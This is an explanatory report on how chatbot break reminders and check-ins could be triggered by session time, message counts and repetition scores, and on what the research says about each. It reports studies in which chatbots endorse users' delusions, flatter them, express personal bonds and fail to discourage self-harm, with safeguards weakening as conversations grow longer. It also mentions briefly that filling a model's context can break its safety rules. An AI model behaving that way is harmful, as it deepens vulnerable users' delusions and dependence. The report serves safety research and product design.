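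Adam's Law limits time in a "single continuous usage session" but defines neither "continuous" nor "session". Suppose the company uses clock time and a 30-minute gap limit. The boy starts at 7:00, stops at 7:40 and comes back at 8:05. His pause was only 25 minutes, so he is still in the first session, which is now 65 minutes old. The software shuts him out, although he has chatted for only 20 minutes. If he tries again at 8:11, more than 30 minutes will have passed since his last message, so a new session begins and he can continue.

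The statute doesn't set a minimum pause between sessions, so a company can decide how much the one-hour limit interrupts use. If a company counts a new session after a gap of more than 15 minutes, a child could chat for an hour, wait sixteen minutes and chat for another hour. The daily limit would then stop them, but only on that company's chatbots, because the law counts time on the chatbots "under the operator's control". A child who uses two companies' apps could chat for four hours a day.

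The two limits may use different kinds of time. The session limit covers time that a child spends "in" a session, which sounds like clock time. The daily limit covers time spent "chatting", which sounds closer to active time. A company could reasonably count the boy's session as 75 minutes and his daily total as 40 minutes. An earlier version of the session limit applied instead to one hour on "a single conversation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The final wording is an improvement, because a child could have avoided the earlier limit by opening a new chat.

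The session limit also has no exception for a child who is in distress when the hour ends. The law separately requires companies to refer children to a crisis service where appropriate, and a careful company would presumably let that exchange finish before closing the session. But the law doesn't specify how companies should reconcile the two duties.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

Neither California statute explains its numbers. SB 243 contains no legislative findings, and the only findings in Adam's Law concern the confidentiality of companies' audit documents. *A Victory for Children*, the press release on Adam's Law from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists time limits among the default settings without saying why a session should last one hour and not two.

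The Assembly committee did present evidence that chatbots can harm young people. It described lawsuits over suicides, reports of psychosis after prolonged use, and a warning from Minnesota's attorney general that overuse is one of the main risks. In one of these cases, a 23-year-old man died after a conversation of about four hours, while Adam Raine's conversations went on for months. Such cases make long use a reasonable concern, but they include no comparison between users who stopped after an hour and users who went on for three. A limit on one evening's session also would not address a relationship that develops over months of shorter sessions.

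The committee also reprinted a letter in which 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for sixteen safeguards. These include safety tests, warnings, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, but no time limit or break reminder.

Nobody should treat one, two or three hours as an established point at which chatbot use becomes harmful. The times in the table range from one hour in Washington to three in Oregon for the same kind of user, which suggests that nobody has found such a point. Lawmakers can still reasonably choose a round number without an experiment, because they often have to draw a line somewhere, and a parent can change the limits in Adam's Law if they don't suit the child.

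### Daily use and loneliness in a four-week trial

A time threshold can serve two purposes, which need different evidence. If it is meant to identify users who are already in trouble, so that a check-in reaches them, elapsed time only has to be associated with harm, regardless of which causes the other. If it is meant to prevent harm by ending the session, elapsed time has to contribute to the harm, because otherwise ending the session won't help.

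The best-known evidence on chatbots comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Each group combined one way of interacting (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages and answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

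By the end of the study, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot and showed more signs of problematic use. This held for every mode of interaction and every type of conversation.

This link doesn't prove that chatting makes people lonely, even though the study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the voice and the subject of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat beyond the few minutes a day that the study asked for. Someone who was already lonely may have chosen to chat more. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week may have become lonelier and also had more empty evenings. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would deal with the first problem but not the second. To test the effect of time itself, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to, say, ten minutes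 a day and others to an hour.

Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes of use a day, far below any legal threshold. A three-hour session would be more than thirty times as long. The study related harm to daily totals over a month, not to the length of a single session. It therefore gives some support for tracking a user's average use over several weeks, but it can't show that anything changes after the first hour or the third.

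Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied ordinary use of the same service. They used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. As in the trial, people chose how much to use the service. The results support treating heavy use as a rough sign of possible dependence, but they give no reason to expect that cutting someone off would make them less dependent.

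### Session length among young adults

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared session length with other measures of time. In the summer of 2025, the researchers questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Participants rated how much they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The researchers classed the 74 who agreed somewhat or strongly as dependent, and the other 216 as not.

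The participants also described their use in four ways, and the table gives the rank correlation of each with self-described dependence. A rank correlation is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Measure of time | Correlation with dependence | Dependent group (median) | Others (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
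| Change in use over time | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Time since first use | 0.21 | 4 on a 7-point scale | 4 on a 7-point scale |
| Length of a session | 0.17 | 2 on a 7-point scale | 2 on a 7-point scale |

The two groups differed in frequency and growth, but not in session length. The median session was at point 2 of the scale for both groups, so any threshold above that point would have flagged at most half of the people who called themselves dependent.

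A rough calculation shows how much the difference between 0.17 and 0.53 matters. Suppose dependence and use both follow bell curves and a designer flags the top 5% of users. About a quarter of the whole sample called themselves dependent. Just under 40% of the flagged users would be dependent if the designer ranked users by session length, compared with about 70% if the designer ranked them by frequency. Both shares would be much lower in a service where the harm affects far fewer than a quarter of users.

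The correlation for session length was not zero, though. Milton and colleagues made many comparisons at once, so they used a strict test to avoid chance findings, and they ignored small differences between the groups. They could therefore have missed a weak link. Half the sample was at one of the two lowest points on the scale, so the study probably included few people who talk for three hours at a stretch. It provides little evidence on whether those people are at risk.

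What participants meant by "dependent" is also a problem. They described their dependence with the word "frequently" and its synonyms, often opening with "I use [AI chatbots] frequently". If people call themselves dependent partly because they use a chatbot often, the question partly builds in a link between frequency and dependence. Most of them meant that they relied on the chatbot for work, study and decisions. Only five of the dependent participants used chatbots for companionship, and the typical dependent participant gave the lowest possible answer to a statement about emotional dependence. Companion apps might produce a different pattern, since spending a long evening with a simulated partner is a different activity from asking twenty quick questions about an essay.

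All the measures of use were the participants' own estimates, and people estimate their screen time badly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 comparisons and found a correlation of only 0.38 between self-reported and device-recorded use. People may find it easier to estimate how often they open a chatbot than how long they usually stay. If so, memory errors would weaken the result for session length more than for frequency.

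California and New York require warnings after three hours of use, but Milton and colleagues found that dependence was associated with how often people turned to a chatbot. They suggest that lawmakers consider frequency, but rightly caution that their findings are not enough to justify immediate reform. The study is a good reason to record frequency alongside session length and compare the two in real logs, but not to abandon session length, particularly in companion apps.

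### Logged gaming time and wellbeing

Video game researchers have had better records of time spent than most chatbot researchers. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, obtained playing times from the makers of two games and surveyed more than 3,000 of the players. People who had played more reported slightly higher wellbeing. The study compared players at one point in time, so the link may exist because happier people had more time to play.

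In a larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) combined company records for seven games with three surveys over six weeks, covering 38,935 players. They tested whether people who played more than usual in one period felt better or worse in the next, which is a stronger test than comparing heavy players with light ones. The effect was close to zero in both directions. They estimated that an average player would have to play about ten extra hours a day to notice any change in wellbeing. People's reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to felt better than those who felt they had to.

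These game studies are the strongest evidence against treating time spent as harmful in itself, but they apply only partly to chatbots. Unlike chatbots, the games did not give players personal advice or agree with their theories. An average effect near zero could also hide harm to a few heavy players, the kind of people a wellbeing trigger is meant to help. The studies tracked general wellbeing over weeks, so they can't rule out a bad night's sleep after a long session. The finding about motivation does apply to chatbots, but a timer can't measure motivation.

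### Frequency and growth as alternative signals

Someone who opens a chatbot twenty times a day for four minutes each time uses it for 80 minutes without any session coming near an hour. No break reminder in the table would reach this person, and neither would the limits in Adam's Law. If the problem is that they can't make a decision without asking the chatbot first, the number of visits is a better sign of it than the length of any one visit.

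Frequency is the number of sessions, so it also depends on the gap limit. The boy in the log had five sessions under a 15-minute limit but one under a 60-minute limit. A longer gap limit therefore makes session length more likely to trigger an intervention and makes frequency less likely to trigger one. A designer who uses both should set the gap limit before choosing the thresholds.

A simple measure of growth divides the number of sessions in the past week by the weekly average over the previous four weeks. A value of 2 means the person had twice as many sessions as their recent average. This avoids flagging someone who has always used the chatbot heavily without trouble. But the value can also rise because of an exam, a new job or a week in bed with flu, and it can't be calculated for someone who joined last week.

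A trigger that compares each week's use with the average of the previous four weeks can miss slow growth altogether. If someone's use rises by 10% every week, it will be nearly seven times as high after twenty weeks, but each week will be only about 1.26 times the average of the previous four. A trigger set at twice the average would never fire. Comparing the current week with the user's first month would catch this growth, but it would also catch many people who have simply found the chatbot useful. In Milton and colleagues' study, even the typical non-dependent participant reported a small increase in use.

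The history needed for both signals can be just a list of dates and times, with no record of the conversations. Adam's Law requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default for children, but it exempts information necessary to ensure the child's safety, and a record of visits might qualify. A list of visits can still reveal, for instance, that somebody is awake at three every morning.

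Neither frequency nor growth suits a break reminder very well. Someone who has just opened the app for the twentieth time that day has nothing to take a break from yet. A check-in makes more sense, and it could appear once a week, outside any conversation, because neither signal changes much from minute to minute.

### The case for the clock

Elapsed time has practical advantages even though it is a weak predictor. Measuring it takes little computation. Because it doesn't depend on what people write, it works equally well in Finnish and in English, and for people who never mention their feelings. It also protects privacy better than any signal based on content. A company could run the clock on the user's device and send nothing to its servers, although the clock would then miss time spent on other devices.

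An outside auditor who has the timestamps and the gap limit can also recalculate every session and check whether the reminder appeared when it should have. To check a rule that triggers when a user "seems dependent", the auditor would first have to decide what dependence looks like in a transcript. Adam's Law requires independent audits, the first by January 1, 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and the auditor must describe how the company complies with the default settings, which include the time limits. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. For violations, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child if the company was negligent and up to $15,000 if it acted intentionally, and penalties of that size are easier to justify when both sides can measure the time.

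Users can check elapsed time too. Someone who reads that they have been chatting for two hours can look at their watch. They may not care, but the reminder makes no insulting claim for them to dispute. However, the software has to describe accurately what it measured. If it told the boy at ten o'clock that he had been chatting for three hours, he could truthfully reply that he had chatted for only 40 minutes. "You started this chat three hours ago" would be accurate.

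Another argument for time limits doesn't depend on prediction. A speed limit applies to every driver, including those who would never crash, because it reduces the danger for everyone on the road. Similarly, a limit on session length might reduce every user's exposure to problems that arise in long conversations, such as weakened safeguards. But road engineers know that speed makes crashes worse, whereas neither the trial nor the surveys tested whether shorter chatbot sessions reduce harm.

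Elapsed time is most convincing as a trigger when the harm is lost sleep, because someone who is still typing is awake. Even then, duration alone is the wrong measure. In Oregon, a child will be due a first break reminder after three hours at any time of day, so one who starts chatting at 9 p.m. will not be due a reminder until midnight. Under Adam's Law, a child who starts at 11 p.m. reaches the session limit at midnight. If the company counts by calendar day, the two-hour allowance also renews at midnight, so the child could have two more hours after a short pause. A rule intended to protect sleep should therefore use local time as well as minutes elapsed, and count the whole night as part of the same day.

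## Message count and conversation length

A message count does not rise while a user leaves a chat open during dinner, but a timer may include the whole meal. The count also roughly indicates how much the chatbot has said and how full its context window is. This window is the text a language model can take into account when it writes a reply, and it normally includes the conversation so far.

Context windows used to be small. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), the original ChatGPT could handle 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3,000 words. It lost access to the start of the conversation after a few exchanges. Some models now handle more than a million tokens, so something a user wrote weeks ago can still affect today's reply.

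### Four ways to count

Suppose three people use the same chatbot on the same day. A programmer has four 90-minute sessions and pastes in long files. A woman plays out a fantasy story for an hour, with messages going back and forth quickly. A man whose partner has just left him opens the chatbot five times for twenty minutes each and writes in short bursts. The figures below are invented and include both the user's and the chatbot's messages.

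| Measure | Programmer | Role-player | Distressed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the longest session | 45 | 150 | 40 |
| Messages in the day | 180 | 150 | 200 |
| Messages per minute of use | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total words in the day | 60,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |

Each measure ranks the three people in a different order. A threshold of 100 messages per session would interrupt only the role-player, who may be enjoying herself. The distressed man ranks first by daily count, but the programmer is close behind. Messages per minute mostly reflects how people type. The man ranks last by total words, which is the best guide to how full the context window is.

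The designer also has to decide what counts as a message. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit an earlier message or ask for a new version of a reply. Moore and colleagues, who studied the logs of 19 harmed users, followed a single branch of each tree. Under that method, someone who asks for ten new versions of an answer, hoping that the chatbot will agree, reads eleven replies, but only one is counted.

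### Why length might change the chatbot

The main argument for counting messages is that the chatbot may behave worse as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Its example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. It didn't say how many messages this took or how often it happened.

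The American Psychiatric Association's *Need a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots?* (2026) also describes some evidence linking extended conversations to more adverse events, and gives weakening safeguards as the likely reason. It cites no study for either point.

Long conversations may reinforce a chatbot's earlier behaviour because language models adapt to patterns in their context, including their own replies. If a chatbot has agreed fifty times that the user has discovered a hidden force in physics, the easiest way to continue the text is to agree again. Nicholls and colleagues note that people exploit the same property to break a model's safety rules, by filling its context with examples of the behaviour they want.

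Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this effect in the logs of the same 19 harmed users. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly that influence faded. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one chatbot reply. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies took about 2.5 replies to halve, so it built up into the largest influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. These patterns in the order of messages can't prove that one message caused another.

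Those estimates also show the weakness of a simple count. If the influence halves every 2.5 replies, only about 6% of it remains after ten replies without delusional content. A conversation would then stay delusional because new delusional messages keep arriving, not because of its length.

### Experiments with longer conversations

Nicholls and colleagues tested how five models replied to worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication, after different amounts of conversation history. The history came from a 116-turn conversation with an earlier model, in which one of the researchers played a vulnerable user who came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. The researchers gave each model none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the worrying messages. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

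GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely with the full history than without it, apparently because the history gave them more evidence that something was wrong.

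The conversation was only about 30,000 tokens, which filled less than a quarter of GPT-4o's context window and 3% of Gemini's, so neither model was running out of room. The conversation's content probably mattered more than its length, but the experiment can't fully separate the two because the conversation became more delusional as it got longer.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models short passages from real conversations of 18 harmed users and scored the models' replies to each user message. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also added earlier messages from the same conversation. When they added 350, the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

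Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies expressing a personal bond by about 6. The rate at which the model discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. Conversation length had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm. These changes remained after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Designers can't determine from these slopes alone whether to act at message 100 or message 300.

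GPT-5.4 got worse with more history while the older GPT-5.2 Instant got better, which may be due to the type of history. In the simulation story, the extra turns contained increasingly obvious warning signs. In *DelusionEval*, the model always received the worrying passage, and the extra messages came before it, so they may have added more agreeable chatbot replies than warnings. Both experiments also used a history that another model had helped to write, and a newer model's own replies might have kept the conversation from getting that far.

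Shorter tests also show differences between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT and a simulated user. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end. The two models' averages over the whole conversation were about the same, so reporting only averages would have hidden this difference. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in 67% of delusional conversations at the first sign of mild distress and reached its maximum rate by turn 8. Two small open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, hardly intervened at any point.

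The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates in May for risks that emerge over time. But the GPT-5.4 results, published that August, still show an effect of length. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these experiments don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

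### Conversation lengths in harmful transcripts

Most of the 4,761 conversations that Moore and colleagues collected were short, but 18 of the 19 users had at least one with more than 400 messages, and the longest had 5,067. A threshold of 400 messages per conversation would therefore have triggered a reminder or check-in at least once for almost every user in the study.

That is high sensitivity, but the study included no unharmed users, so it can't show how many of them would also have passed 400 messages. If 0.07% of users are affected, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible psychosis or mania, and 5% of the others have a conversation that long, only about one alert in 76 would reach an affected user. The people who donated these logs may also have had unusually long conversations, since many came from a support group and some had appeared in news stories.

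The logs also don't record when the harm began, so it is unclear whether the conversations were already long by then. Of the fourteen users with more than one conversation, twelve had their longest in the first half of their history, which fits the idea that a very long conversation started the harm. But a user may already have been deluded by message 40 of a conversation that reached 1,400.

Other results suggest that the content of a conversation made it longer. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such topics could encourage heavy use or result from it. Probably both happen, and reinforce each other, as when a user stays because the chatbot has declared its love and then receives several hundred more messages of the same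 kind. A reminder triggered by message count would come late in this process.

### Where a count goes wrong

Turns are difficult to count in spoken conversation. People speak in short bursts and interrupt, so ten minutes of talking can produce as many turns as an hour of typing. Software may also record a cough or a voice from the television as a turn. A threshold based on typed conversations would probably trigger reminders too early for voice users.

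Pasted documents cause the opposite error. A user who pastes in a 40,000-word diary and asks what it reveals has sent one message, but the diary takes up more of the context than the 116-turn conversation about the simulation. A designer who cares about the model's context should count words or tokens, although neither count can distinguish a long diary from a long legal contract.

Agents, chatbots that carry out tasks by themselves, can generate dozens of messages while the user is away. They search the web, run programs and read the results, and the log may record each step as a message. Counting only the user's messages makes more sense for a break reminder. Tracking the state of the model requires counting the agent's steps too, because they take up context.

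Opening a new chat resets a per-conversation message count to zero. It may also give the model a fresh start, unless the chatbot carries memories between chats. Users can also carry material over themselves. One person in Moore and colleagues' study had a chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations. Neither *DelusionEval* nor Kirgis and colleagues tested memory, so the effect of a new chat in products with memory is largely unknown.

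Some harm also develops with very few messages. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user drifted into psychosis over thirty days while sending one message a day to each of fifteen models. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat this as a possible clinical problem between days 3 and 6, while four other models never did. A message-count threshold suitable for ordinary users would not be reached at one message a day.

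Dependence can build up in a similar way. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who used chatbots for emotional support, some of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks and moved on to personal ones so gradually that many didn't notice. Counting messages per conversation would miss this shift, although a weekly total might show some of it.

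### Changing the model's context instead

If a chatbot's replies get worse as its context fills up, a break reminder doesn't address the cause, because every earlier message will still be in the context when the user returns. Changing the context would address it more directly.

A designer could repeat the safety instructions at intervals so that they aren't hundreds of messages behind the latest exchange. In a small test described in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic reminders to the model with a single instruction and with no intervention, using nine simulated users and conversations of 12 turns. Twelve turns is very short compared with the 350 messages added in *DelusionEval*, so a designer would need to repeat the comparison with much longer conversations.

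Another option is to adjust the replies to the user's apparent state. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested this kind of intervention and concluded that chatbots need not amplify delusional language over a conversation. Adjusting replies this way requires software that reads and scores the messages, so it loses the privacy advantage of counting them.

A company could also cap the number of turns and then make the user start a new chat. This would remove the chatbot's earlier replies, which had the largest accumulated influence in Mehta and colleagues' analysis. But it would also remove the evidence that helped Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant respond more safely. If a user mentioned suicide in the old chat, that information has to carry over to the new one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on this problem.

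A cap could make things worse for some users. Moore and colleagues found that many users in their study believed "their" chatbot was conscious, feared it would be erased, and devised rituals to carry its memory from one session to the next. Ending the conversation at message 200 might confirm that fear. A cap seems safer as a default for new users of companion apps than as a sudden change for someone who already has a 1,000-message relationship.

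Repeating the instructions has a great practical advantage over a break reminder, because the user needn't see it. If the counter triggers it in a harmless conversation about a spreadsheet, it only uses a little computing time and perhaps makes the reply slightly more cautious. The company can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. To choose the threshold, it could replay long conversations at several lengths and see when its own model's replies start to get worse.

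It would have to repeat that test after every update. Kirgis and colleagues compared results for the developer version of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name hadn't changed.

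## Semantic repetition: detecting a conversation that goes in circles

A woman using a companion app might ask five times in one night whether a quarrel was her fault. Software can detect the repetition by comparing the meanings of her messages. It is much harder to tell whether the repetition is harmful, because most of the evidence is about people brooding alone or talking to friends and family, not to chatbots.

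### Why repetition might indicate harm

Psychologists use the term rumination for passive, repeated dwelling on one's own distress and problems. *Cross‐Cultural Influences on the Association Between Rumination and Psychopathology* pooled studies from several cultures and found a strong correlation (0.50) between rumination and symptoms of depression. The correlation doesn't show which came first.

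Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Associations Between Rumination and the Incidence of First‐Episode Major Depressive Disorder*, followed 6,985 first-year students in China who had never had major depression. A year later, 158 (2.26%) had developed it. Students who dwelt more on their symptoms were more likely to develop it, with an odds ratio of 1.72 (presumably per standard deviation on the questionnaire) after adjustment for existing depressive symptoms and stressful events. Brooding, which is probably closer to what the woman is doing, predicted depression when Guo and colleagues tested it alone, but not once they included the other measures.

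Their best model, which also used facts such as age and recent stress, had a sensitivity of 57.1% and a specificity of 74.7%. At a base rate of 2.26%, this gives a positive predictive value of about 5%. The students had answered 22 direct questions about their thinking, which is better information than a chatbot is likely to get from a conversation about a quarrel.

Other long-term results are mixed. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress*, a systematic review, describes one study in which rumination and depression each predicted the other four years later, and another in which rumination did not predict depressive symptoms after a year. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy* cites several experiments in which rumination worsened people's mood, which is some evidence of cause.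 *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* reports that studies suggest the process of repetitive thinking predicts mental illness better than its content does, which gives some support for looking at repetition instead of subject matter.

Excessive reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking other people for comfort they have already given. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) combined 38 studies of 6,973 people and found a correlation of 0.32 between this habit and depression measured at the same time. The habit matters even more in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people perform rituals to relieve distressing, intrusive thoughts. Asking "Are you sure I locked the door?" can be such a ritual. The answer brings relief, but the doubt returns, and performing the ritual tends to make the disorder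 worse.

When someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder keeps asking for reassurance, friends and relatives eventually tire of answering. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot removes this limit, because a patient can keep rephrasing the question until the answer fits the doubt exactly. They worry that this could undermine exposure therapy, in which patients face a fear without performing their compulsive ritual. But they present this as a hypothesis and note that no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance interferes with what patients learn from exposure.

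*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examined 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. Of these, 31 described compulsions that involved AI, mainly asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. One person had started taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of their friends, who apparently thought the disorder had improved. Barkhuff searched for posts about AI, so these numbers can't show how common the problem is. About 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, and *Untouched*, an article on touch in OCD, cites a study in which nearly half of people with the disorder sought reassurance from others. Together, these figures suggest that around 1% of Americans have OCD that involves seeking reassurance from others at some point in their lives, and fewer at any given time.

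Friends can also prolong each other's distress through co-rumination, which means discussing a problem at length, speculating about it and concentrating on how bad it feels. *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* reports a six-month study of 274 pairs of friends. Among the adolescents in the study, co-rumination helped explain how depressive symptoms spread between friends, but ordinary self-disclosure did not.

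The two-year study *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring of Mothers* found that co-rumination predicted the onset of depression only in young people whose mothers had a history of it. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) found that co-rumination with online friends seemed to protect socially anxious adolescents against depressive symptoms. The finding on contagion applies poorly to chatbots because a chatbot has no depression for the user to catch, but a chatbot could keep the discussion going long after a friend would have needed to sleep.

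### From messages to a repetition score

An embedding model produces the list of numbers for each message, called a vector, which usually has several hundred entries or more. Vectors for messages with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors, a and b, agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product, a · b, is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the messages have little in common.

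To score a stretch of conversation, the software takes the user's last k messages and averages the similarity of every pair:

R = [2 ÷ (k × (k − 1))] × the sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs

*Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) uses much the same average to compare comments on rumours with other comments. For a chatbot, the last step is to compare R with the same user's past scores:

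z = (R − the user's usual R) ÷ the standard deviation of the user's R

Suppose k is 4 and the woman's last four messages are those below. The vectors are invented and have only three numbers each, so the arithmetic is easy to check.

1. "Was the quarrel my fault?" (6, 3, 2)
2. "Did I start it, though?" (6, 2, 3)
3. "What time do the shops open tomorrow?" (2, −3, 6)
4. "I can't stop thinking I caused this." (3, 6, 2)

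Each vector has a length of 7, so the denominator is always 7 × 7 = 49. For messages 1 and 2, the dot product is 6 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 48, and the similarity is 48 ÷ 49 = 0.98.

| Pair of messages | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 48 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 3 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 4 | 40 | 0.82 |
| 2 and 3 | 24 | 0.49 |
| 2 and 4 | 36 | 0.73 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average of the six similarities is 0.55. If her usual score is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then z is 2.5, and a rule with a threshold of 2 would fire.

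The example also shows a weakness of averaging. Without the question about the shops, the average would be 0.84, so a single practical question hides much of the repetition. People who are upset still ask practical questions. A larger k makes the score steadier but includes more unrelated messages.

Comparing each user's repetition score with their own past scores avoids flagging a nurse who asks about wound care all day. But it fails for new users, who have no past scores, and for people who have always used the chatbot to go over the same worry. Their usual score is already high, so the rule may never flag them, although it was meant to.

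The threshold also depends on the embedding model. Mistry and Minai (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Sentence Embedding Models for Assessing Semantic Variation*, ran several models on whole books and found that most produced highly correlated patterns of similarity, with some differences. Two models may therefore agree on which passages are repetitive but score them differently, so a company that changes its embedding model should set the threshold again.

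Embeddings can also miss a change of mind. "It was my fault" and "It wasn't my fault" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they often get similar vectors. If the woman went from saying the first to saying the second, the software might count her progress as another repetition.

### Other ways to detect a loop

A designer who only wants to catch repeated questions can compare each new message with every earlier one and keep the highest similarity score. This works even if unrelated messages come in between. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, did this for more than 84,000 conversations about money or health. They ignored greetings, thanks and very short replies, then compared the remaining messages by shared words and spelling instead of embeddings. A message counted as a repetition if its best match scored at least 0.72 out of 1, a threshold they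 chose after checking examples by hand.

Word matching takes little compute and is easy to audit. It gives "Was the quarrel my fault?" and "Was the whole quarrel my fault tonight?" a similarity score of 0.85, because the second message contains both of the first one's main words. But "Am I to blame?" contains neither word and scores zero. Anxious people often rephrase their questions, so word matching would probably miss many of the conversations in which they go in circles.

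Some users return to the same topic for weeks without repeating themselves in any single conversation. To detect this, software can convert each message into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors into clusters, and count the days on which each cluster appears. Someone who asks about the same mole every Sunday night would stand out. The company would need to keep the vectors for weeks, and they aren't anonymous, because other software can partly reconstruct a text from its vector.

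A language model could also read the recent messages and judge whether the user has added a new fact, feeling or decision. It could recognize "It wasn't my fault" as a change, which the similarity score might not. It would cost more to run, and its judgements would be harder for an outsider to check.

The software can also compare the chatbot's replies with the user's messages. Moore and colleagues found that 36.3% of the chatbot's messages in the delusional conversations they studied summarized what the user had expressed. Some of this is good listening. But if a user returns to an idea and the chatbot restates it each time with more enthusiasm, both are going in circles. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who began with a 50% belief in a false claim and updated it rationally. They almost never became 99% sure of the claim with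 an impartial chatbot, but they could with one that tended to agree with them. A similarity score would catch only part of this problem, because a chatbot can agree in new words. When the score does show that the chatbot is repeating the user, the obvious remedy is to change the chatbot's next reply.

### How accurate the methods are

No known study has tested whether semantic repetition identifies chatbot users who are being harmed, or whether a check-in triggered by repetition helps them. The published accuracy figures are for related tasks.

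The closest evidence from chatbots is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also completed a depression questionnaire. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations among the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms, compared with 3.1% among the others. Among people with at least six active months, those with more symptoms also had more months in which such conversations exceeded 5% of their use. This supports looking for themes that recur over a long period. But "mental health" is a broad theme, and someone may discuss insomnia in March and a divorce in June without going in circles.

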